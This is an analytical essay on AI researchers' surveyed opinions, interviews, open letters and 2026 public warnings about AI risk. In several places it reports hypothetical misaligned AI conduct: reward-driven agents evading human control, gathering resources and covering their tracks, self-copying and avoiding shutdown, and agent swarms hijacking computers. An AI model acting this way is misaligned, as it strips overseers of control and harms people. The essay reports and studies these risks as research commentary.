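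Many of the worries that researchers wrote down in 2024 were about things they could already see, such as fake videos, confident errors and exaggerated advertising. If people mostly name what they have seen, incidents in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions could raise the share who fear a loss of control, and AI-assisted crime could raise the share who fear malicious use. But alarming news doesn't always make researchers more worried. The average probability that ESPAI respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell between 2022 and 2023, despite the arrival of ChatGPT.

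## Surveys that ask what should be done

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). How well that majority represents the field depends on whom the organisers asked and how they worded the questions.

Policy preferences are a useful test of how serious a concern is. A researcher can rate deepfakes an "extreme" concern without giving anything up, but slower progress would delay results that the same researcher may have spent years working towards. Thomas Dietterich complained to Scientific American that ESPAI concentrates on how much people should worry, instead of analysing risks carefully and looking for policies to reduce them. That is fair to most of the survey, but Grace's team did ask how fast AI should progress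 and how much priority safety research should get. Dietterich also complained that respondents had to assume HLMI will exist, but these two questions did not require that.

### How fast AI should develop

In 2023 the team asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Sandkühler and colleagues report that 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Overall, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster.

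Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This rules out a common objection to slowing down, that less careful rivals would take the lead. The 35% would therefore like everyone to slow down together, but some of them might still oppose a slowdown by their own employer or country alone.

In the same round, 51% of those asked about "human inability to control" AI gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. The survey software assigned questions at random, so we can compare this share with the 35% who wanted slower progress. Even if everyone in that 35% also gave at least a 10% chance, about 16 in every 100 respondents would do so without wanting AI to slow down (51 − 35 = 16). That is nearly a third of those who gave at least 10%. Their views aren't necessarily inconsistent, since they may think the likely benefits justify the gamble,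 or that a few more years wouldn't make AI any easier to control.

The UCL team asked whether researchers agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", and first published the results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents were against developing AI that fast, while 29% were in favour. The statement is extreme, so someone who is happy with the current pace but believes faster development is possible should disagree with it. The four in ten therefore probably include many people who would have chosen "current speed" in ESPAI.

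Researchers may be turning against rapid progress, but these results (35% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and more than half in 2026) can't establish that. ESPAI and the UCL team surveyed different groups. ESPAI offered no option to stop, and it covered all AI progress, including medical software that few people would want to delay. As Sandle describes it, the 2026 result concerns only frontier AI. People may also want the ability to slow down later without wanting a slowdown now. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), for example, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

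Even if surveys used identical wording, their results would be hard to compare across years, because the "current speed" they ask about changes. Suppose a researcher thinks AI should progress at one and a half times its 2023 pace. In 2023 she would have answered "somewhat faster". If the pace has tripled since then, she now wants it halved, and her answers would make her seem more cautious than before although her opinion hasn't changed.

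A single question about pace also misses differences between kinds of AI. When O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked how governments should change their funding for AI, they found clear support for healthcare and education and much less enthusiasm for military uses. A researcher who wants better cancer screening soon but wants autonomous weapons delayed or never built can't express both preferences in one answer about "global AI progress".

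### More safety research

Three rounds of ESPAI have asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. The table gives the shares of respondents who answered "more" or "much more".

| Round | Number of answers | Wanted higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

This is better evidence of a trend than the results on pace, because the wording stayed nearly the same. The rise between 2016 and 2022 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two-point rise after that could easily be. Society was presumably already doing more safety research in 2022 than in 2016, in which case the later respondents wanted an increase from a higher level. The rise may not mean that anyone changed their mind, because each round surveyed people who had recently published, and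 newcomers to the field may have held different views from those who were there in 2016.

It is less clear which kind of safety research respondents wanted more of. Grace's team defined it as any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", as opposed to improving what they can do. That includes keeping a superintelligent system under control, but also stopping a recruitment program from marking down women. All respondents saw four examples, and in 2023 half of them saw a fifth, about bias. Sandkühler and colleagues found that adding it made no difference to the answers. Perhaps respondents already had bias in mind or paid little attention to the examples.

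ESPAI's questions about Russell's argument give some idea of how much of this demand concerns machines with the wrong goals. Only 31% of those who answered thought that working on the problem he describes is more valuable now than working on other problems in AI, less than half the share who wanted more safety research. The comparison is rough, because a person can think society neglects a problem without ranking it above other problems in the field. But it suggests that many researchers who want more safety research are thinking partly of other dangers.

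Respondents to the question about safety research also didn't have to say what society should do less of in exchange, and researchers may be inclined to favor more research. Twice as many ESPAI respondents wanted more safety research as wanted slower progress. That is roughly what one would expect if many researchers are concerned enough to support precautions but not enough to accept a delay.

### General AI, responsibility and regulation

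In 2025, an AAAI panel published a survey of 475 respondents that put the choice more bluntly. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. The 77% figure is weak evidence of support for caution, because hardly anyone would favor an unacceptable balance. "Risk" here could also mean anything from wrong answers to extinction.

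In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches, which means building bigger models with more data and computing power, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 53% both doubted scaling and put the balance of risks and benefits first (76 + 77 − 100 = 53). These people may not have given up much by ranking AGI second, since they didn't expect the field's main method to produce it anyway. The 77% therefore partly reflects what researchers in 2025 thought was possible. The choices of the other 24% would be more informative, because they had more to give up.

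In the UCL team's survey, two-thirds of respondents agreed that responsibility for the real-world effects of AI systems should lie with those who make them. O'Donovan and colleagues write that this surprised them, because developers of a technology have often found it easy to blame its users. It is also surprising because many of the same respondents worried most about what users do with AI. Many of them apparently think a company shares the blame when someone else abuses its product.

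The majority who worked at universities may have found it easy to agree if they took the survey's phrase "the people who create AI systems" to mean companies. Responsibility of this kind also fits limited harms best. A company that expects to pay for the damage its product causes has a reason to test it for longer before selling it. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, no one would be left to pay or collect, so a researcher who mainly feared extinction would want a safeguard that acts before the catastrophe. That two-thirds agreed shows that researchers take AI's harms seriously, but not how large they expect those harms to be.

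Questions about training data are a better test of what researchers would give up, because restricting it could make their own work harder. Only a quarter of the UCL respondents thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted companies either to get permission or to let creators opt out. Explicit permission was favored by 43% of company researchers and 47% of academics. Yet hardly any of the open answers named training data as the greatest worry. Researchers will evidently support a rule that could hinder their own work to address a problem that almost none of them puts first, and the same could be true of rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

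The 1,013 experts whom the Pew Research Center surveyed for a study published in 2025 also wanted more regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the experts shared this wish with the public, although they were more optimistic about the technology. Optimism about a technology is compatible with wanting it regulated. But "regulation" is even vaguer than "safety research", since it could mean privacy law or a ban on training models above a certain size. Researchers also don't all think governments do too little. In the UCL survey, 4.0% of the open answers were about regulation, and that code combined fears of too little regulation with fears of too much or the wrong kind. The example the team printed is a complaint about "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions".

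### Reasons for wanting a slowdown

A researcher could hold any of these preferences without fearing a loss of control over AI. Someone who worries about jobs might want slower progress so that workers have time to retrain. Someone who worries about malicious use might want security teams to have time to fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Someone who worries about a few companies becoming too powerful might want to slow the leaders so that others have a chance to catch up. ESPAI's respondents had many such reasons, judging by the scenarios that concerned them most.

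The speed of progress is rarely the main worry. It came up in 1.6% of the UCL survey's open answers, while 1.0% worried that progress might stall. Most people who want a slowdown presumably see it as a way to deal with another concern.

In the UCL survey, a majority of respondents thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and most wanted advanced AI models to be open-source. Once anybody can download a model, its developer can't take it back or stop people from removing its safeguards. Researchers who mainly feared terrorists or uncontrollable machines would therefore have good reason to hesitate over open models. The preference for openness better fits a worry about power concentrated in companies. This evidence isn't conclusive. Some researchers think open models are safer because outsiders can inspect them, and O'Donovan and colleagues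 didn't define "open-source".

Researchers who want AI developed quickly don't necessarily dismiss powerful AI either. In the UCL survey, people who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, though only 5% of them did, so these may well not be the same people who wanted speed. But if people wanted speed mainly because they thought AI would never become powerful, those who expect AGI should have been the ones asking for delay.

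The survey totals don't show whether the researchers who want slower progress are the same ones who worry about catastrophe. Suppose that, out of 1,000 researchers, 400 give catastrophe at least a 10% chance and 350 want slower progress, which is close to ESPAI's results. If half of the 400 worried researchers (200 people) and a quarter of the others (150 people) want a slowdown, then wanting one is a fairly good sign of worry about catastrophe. But the totals would be the same if 35% of each group wanted a slowdown (140 worried researchers and 210 others). In that case, we couldn't infer who fears catastrophe from who wants a slowdown, and most of the people who want one would give catastrophe less than a 10% chance. ESPAI's anonymised data could show which case is closer to the truth.

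All these surveys ask what society should do, not what respondents would do themselves. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on an online forum, proposes that researchers pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for some months, but only if enough of their peers at all the frontier companies make the same pledge. The condition matters because a researcher who stopped alone would give up months of work and barely slow the field. The idea comes partly from synthetic biologists who agreed to halt their own work on "mirror life" because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. A pledge would measure commitment better than a survey answer does, provided signers believed they might have to stop. If the required number looked out of reach, signing would require no more commitment than ticking "somewhat slower" on a survey.

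## Interviews and surveys that probe why researchers disagree

Of two people who build the same kind of AI, one may put the chance of human extinction at 0.1% and the other at 25%. Several studies smaller than ESPAI have investigated why, using interviews, questions about underlying beliefs, and organised debates between people who disagree.

### What researchers say when they reject the argument

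In February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates contacted them by cold email and paid them for a conversation of 40 to 60 minutes. The email asked about the benefits and risks of AI and didn't mention AI safety. The response rate was still very low, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people.

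Gates asked the interviewees about both halves of Russell's case for worry: that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that opinion was divided on both. Those who disagreed often expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or tests to catch it before release. Some thought nobody would design an objective that caused such trouble, as LeCun had argued in 2019. Others said that people have alignment problems with each other too, so there may be a limit to how bad misalignment in machines can get. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about misuse.

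Severin Field based the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* on 42 of these interviews. A language model extracted the main objections, and Field turned the most common ones into nine statements for researchers to rate. Of the 1,090 people Field emailed, 111 responded. Most of those contacted were NeurIPS authors. The others included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers.

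The table gives the share who agreed with each statement and each group's average rating, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
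| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that matters | 57% | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
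| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

In Field's survey, 77% agreed with the last statement (the abstract gives 78%, but the table and main text both give 77%), and 43% called catastrophic risks overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100), presumably because they think the danger deserves attention but other people exaggerate it. The 77% therefore doesn't measure how many expect a catastrophe.

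Field found that answers fell into two patterns. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect drives for self-preservation to emerge and want more precaution. Respondents who thought we should build AGI soon rated the statement about being able to switch AI off at 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who thought we should never build it.

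Field's correlations would look much the same if researchers were spread along a range from one view to the other, so they don't establish that researchers form two camps. Height and weight are also correlated, but people don't fall into two distinct groups by size.

Neither view requires a malevolent machine. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. Another thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Field printed only a selection of these answers, so readers can't tell from them how common these opinions are.

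### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. The survey's best-known figure seems to support this, but the abstract misreports it. The abstract says that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, whereas the results show that 21% knew the term well or fairly well and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The remaining 16% or so presumably knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it, and the true figure is probably higher.

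People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). A more striking difference rests on only about 26 people, who were familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Four of them (15%) thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

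The safety researchers could also produce most of the correlation by themselves. They knew the terms better than anyone else and were far more worried. If a share p of a sample differs from everyone else by d₁ on one scale and d₂ on another, that difference alone creates a correlation of

p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂ / (s₁ × s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two scales. Here p is about 0.09, and the safety researchers rated the "overstated" statement about 1.7 points lower than the others did, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.2. Suppose they were also two steps higher on the five-step familiarity scale, and that it had a similar standard deviation. The result is about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference at all among the other respondents. Field could check this by leaving the safety researchers out.

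Some respondents also accepted something close to the thesis of "instrumental convergence" without knowing the term. About half expected self-preservation drives to emerge and 63% were unfamiliar with the term, so at least 14% were in both groups.

Unlike a correlation, an experiment can test whether reading about the danger causes worry. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages and had them rate the statements before and after. One passage was from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people were left by the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect. People also learn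 little about a subject from a few minutes of reading.

Gates's conversations seem to have worked better. Five to six months later, 51% of those who responded to a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Of the 58 people Gates asked, 24 (41%) said they had changed their mind about something during the interview. Shermohammed and Gates caution that Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed. If none of the other 39 interviewees had changed their minds, the share would be 25%. There was no comparison group, and the interviewees, whom Gates had paid, may have been polite. Still, an hour's conversation with someone who can answer objections may well change researchers' minds more than reading a printed page does.

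Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, since most of the gap remained when people on both sides studied the subject for weeks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical in April and May 2023. They read, made forecasts and argued for eight weeks. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the worried group 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants didn't credit the arguments for their changes.

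The institute concluded that misunderstanding probably wasn't the problem, because each group could summarise the other's case well. However, one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same outcome from an earlier and larger contest, in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much.

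So unfamiliarity probably explains some of the indifference among researchers who have never considered the question, but not the disagreement among those who have. It's also unclear whether researchers new to the question are less worried than others. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%, as the whole sample.

### How capable people expect AI to become

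Researchers who think AGI is impossible have little reason to fear it. In Gates's interviews, 75% said at some point in the conversation that humanity would eventually build it, and 22% said it never would. Shermohammed and Gates found that people who accepted either argument about danger were quite likely to expect AGI, but many who expected AGI still rejected the arguments. In the UCL survey, existential risk or alignment was also more often the main worry among those who think AGI inevitable (5%) than among those who don't (1%).

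Expecting AGI therefore seems almost necessary for this kind of worry, but not enough to produce it. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the worried group 88%, that AI would exceed human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. Yet their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by that date differed by a factor of more than 150.

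The worried group and the sceptics disagreed about what happens after AI reaches that level. The worried group's median forecast for when AI will replace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that physical abilities would matter as well as mental ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The groups also differed on how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everybody, and how well society will respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%.

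The two groups based their forecasts on different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics would change their minds if evaluators found that real systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. But the answer to any single question that will be settled by 2030 was unlikely to close much of the gap between the groups. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to close about 5% of it.

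This is the most detailed evidence on how such disagreements work, but it comes from 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and only two were specialists. The worried participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the effective altruism community. A sceptical machine-learning professor might have quite different reasons from a superforecaster, perhaps doubting on technical grounds that current methods can go much further.

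In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

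Most interviewees worried about speed. In 18 interviews, they said automated research would amplify every other danger, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. An AI that helps a terrorist and an AI with the wrong goal would both arrive sooner and be more capable. Field and colleagues do not list a machine that wishes people harm among the common concerns.

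The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often saw fundamental obstacles, and most of those with little concern about the risks were academics. This fits the idea that beliefs about capability drive concern. But only two of the 25 dismissed self-improving AI altogether, so here too people disagreed more about how fast and how far it would go than about whether it could happen.

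We can't infer from 20 of 25 participants that 80% of AI researchers hold the same view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them found through papers or workshops on related subjects, and recruited ten participants through recommendations and professional contacts. They say that they can't establish a consensus. The counts are also rough, since one person devised the categories and a language model sorted participants' positions on some questions. For instance, the abstract lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but the results list it in only six interviews.

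### How people come to work where they do

Researchers at companies told Field and colleagues that company leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. One participant said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics described a culture where criticism is rewarded and people remember decades of failed promises about AI. Company staff countered that they had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections turn out to be false. The more sceptical participants noted that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

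All of this could change what people believe after they take a job, or at least what they are willing to say. But some participants also mentioned that "deep believers" often leave universities for the frontier companies. If so, university and company researchers would hold different views even if neither workplace changed anyone's mind.

The same problem is more severe for safety specialists. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which reported the 25% median for extinction or permanent disempowerment, warns that its respondents chose to work on existential risk and have probably already concluded that it deserves attention. One commenter adds that people who think AGI is far away have less motivation to become safety leaders, and that people worried about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. Another objects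 that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas. An organiser accepts that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

Selection alone can make safety workers more worried than the typical researcher. Suppose 1,000 students start out in machine learning, and 100 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 30% while the other 900 put it at 2%. If 20 of the worried students and nine of the others go into safety work, the median estimate among safety workers will be 30%, even though most students said 2% and nobody changed their mind. That median would be almost no evidence that 30% is right. It wouldn't show that 30% is wrong either, since people may choose safety work because they have understood something the others missed.

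Selection therefore explains differences between groups better than differences between individuals, because it doesn't tell us what worried the 100 students in the first place. It also can't account for variety within a group, such as the safety leaders, whose estimates ran from 5% to 95%. Leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), perhaps because they all expected AGI within about 20 years, so their timelines varied little.

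None of these studies measured selection directly. That would require surveying students before they choose a career, then surveying the same people years later. The results would show whether safety researchers were already worried before they entered the field, and whether people who join a frontier company become more or less worried.

### Are the people closest to AI the least certain?

Field's results suggest that people who know least about safety research worry least. O'Donovan and colleagues, by contrast, expect those closest to a technology to be less certain about it than people one step removed. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, called this pattern the "certainty trough". Uncertainty is high among those who produce the knowledge, because they know what went wrong in the tests. It is low among those who use the results and trust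 the producers, and high again among outsiders who oppose the technology.

The two claims can both be true because they concern different things. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe somewhere between 1% and 40% is very uncertain and may be quite worried, while one who is sure that the chance is zero is neither uncertain nor worried. Researchers can also be close to the technology without knowing safety theory. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew the most about instrumental convergence, but slightly less than the others about standard machine-learning concepts. They might be the people MacKenzie describes as one stage removed from the technology, in which case we should expect them to be the most certain.

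Field's table shows a hint of this. The safety researchers' averages lie near the ends of the scale for several statements, such as 1.3 for the off switch, whereas the academics' lie near the middle. But an average near the middle, such as 2.9, could come from people who are unsure or from a mixture of firm believers and firm doubters. The standard deviation for the off-switch statement was 1.32 across all respondents. If everyone had chosen 2, 3 or 4, it couldn't have exceeded 1, so quite a few people must have given the most extreme answers. Many researchers apparently hold firm but opposing views on whether we can turn AI off.

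The interviews by Field and colleagues fit the trough less well. Frontier-company staff are as close to the technology as anyone, yet they were more confident than academics about the path to automated research. Selection could explain this, if confident people are more likely to join these companies. The staff may also be confident about only part of the question. One company scientist expected a quick route from good coding to superhuman AI research, but compared what comes afterwards to an "event horizon" that nobody can see past.

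A proper test must measure certainty separately from concern. Its questions could cover the lowest and highest probability of catastrophe that respondents find plausible, and how much of their work is building and training models.

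## Signed statements and public warnings by researchers

Unlike survey respondents, who answer privately and at someone else's request, people who sign an open letter or resign publicly attach their names to an opinion, and a few give up their jobs for it. Researchers have signed at least five prominent statements about the dangers of AI since 2015. In September 2026, one resignation set off weeks of warnings and rebuttals, in which senior researchers at the leading companies gave their own odds of a catastrophe.

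### Five statements, 2015 to 2026

| Statement | What the signatories wanted | Who signed | Danger in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, January 2015 | More research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want | More than 150 people at first and thousands later, many of them AI researchers | Unspecified "pitfalls" |
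| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 1,000 people at first and over 30,000 later, including researchers, executives and members of the public | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control of civilisation |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | More than 350 people at first, mostly researchers and company leaders | Extinction, with no cause given |
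| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 800 people at first and over 100,000 later, including researchers, politicians and celebrities | Economic obsolescence, lost freedom and control, threats to national security, extinction |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development | 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies at first | Progress that outruns people's ability to understand or control AI |

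None of the five statements describes a machine that wishes people harm. The closest is the March 2023 letter's line about nonhuman minds that could replace people, but such minds could do that without hating anyone. Malicious use by people is also nearly absent, although it was the most common worry in the UCL survey. The March 2023 letter's reference to propaganda and the 2025 statement's reference to national security may cover it, but neither text discusses it at length. Organisers pick the dangers they want to draw attention to, so the subjects of these statements are poor evidence of what researchers worry about most. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised three of the five, and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, organised the May 2023 statement.

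Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, all signed the 2015 letter. In 2023 Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the call for a pause, but Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not. LeCun, whose name someone had falsely added to the list, said he disagreed with its premise. That May, Hinton left Google to talk freely about the dangers, and at the end of the month he and Bengio signed the statement on extinction.

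The statement's signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it to 22 words to avoid disagreement among signatories, according to *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*. In *The Problem*, an essay that argues for drastic action against superintelligence, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) note that the signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom they call the field's three most cited living scientists. Their signatures are good evidence that respected researchers, not only cranks, worry about extinction. But people can agree with the statement whether they fear an AI with the wrong goal or a terrorist using an obedient one, and whether they put the chance of extinction at 50% or 0.5%.

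Who signed also depended on what each statement required. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the extinction statement, which committed them to no specific action, but none signed the call for a pause or the 2025 call for a ban, either of which would have stopped work at their own companies.

The July 2026 statement came from staff at AI companies. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026).

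*Pacing the Frontier* argues that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the results. Society may then need more time, but competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everybody down together don't exist yet. News reports sometimes overstated what the signatories wanted. ABC7 Los Angeles ran a CNN story under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), but the signatories wanted only the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) described this more accurately in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

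### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development.

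Coxon argued that the two companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure on it, but he did not accuse either of faking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In his view, researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports his complaint that Anthropic races because it believes it is the only responsible laboratory.

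Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His warning was about systems that nobody had built. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considered the current risks low, a detail that many headlines left out.

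Paul Christiano had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit when he published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) on 9 September. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano argues that AI may become able to do all AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps only after several years. Each improvement would produce more and better automated researchers, which would find further improvements. He thinks six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. Meanwhile, companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to evade human control, gather resources and cover their tracks. If developers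 build a superintelligence this way without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

In Christiano's account, the AI covers its tracks only to protect its reward, though the behavior sounds villainous. The cleaning robot that guards its camera shutter does the same on a much smaller scale. Christiano also cited a recent post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

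The executives followed on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed with it (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The blogger Manton Reece, in a post also called *Pacing the Frontier*, quotes Altman's promise to match one of Amodei's commitments by giving independent evaluators access like that of employees.

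Amodei's main example was less extreme than Hubinger's. In a commentary with the same title as the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes Amodei's worry that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That is far beyond a bounded technical risk, but it isn't an existential risk, because the world could recover. Readers who saw both warnings in the same week could easily have confused them.

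Downes doubted that Amodei's measures would be enough to address the danger, and pointed to Anthropic's own position that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described the same difficulty in July. For example, two companies might each think the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both race, 15% if it stops while its less careful rival continues, and 3% if both slow down. Deciding alone, each would keep racing because 10% is lower than 15%, although both would prefer 3%. So people can sincerely fear what they are building and still continue. But the two companies can't each be more careful than the other, so at least one has misjudged what would happen if it stopped.

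Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that the companies exaggerate how much slowing down is purely a coordination problem. In *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report of 29 September in The Jerusalem Post, he said their idea of pacing the frontier amounts to "don't speed up a lot", and that people doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

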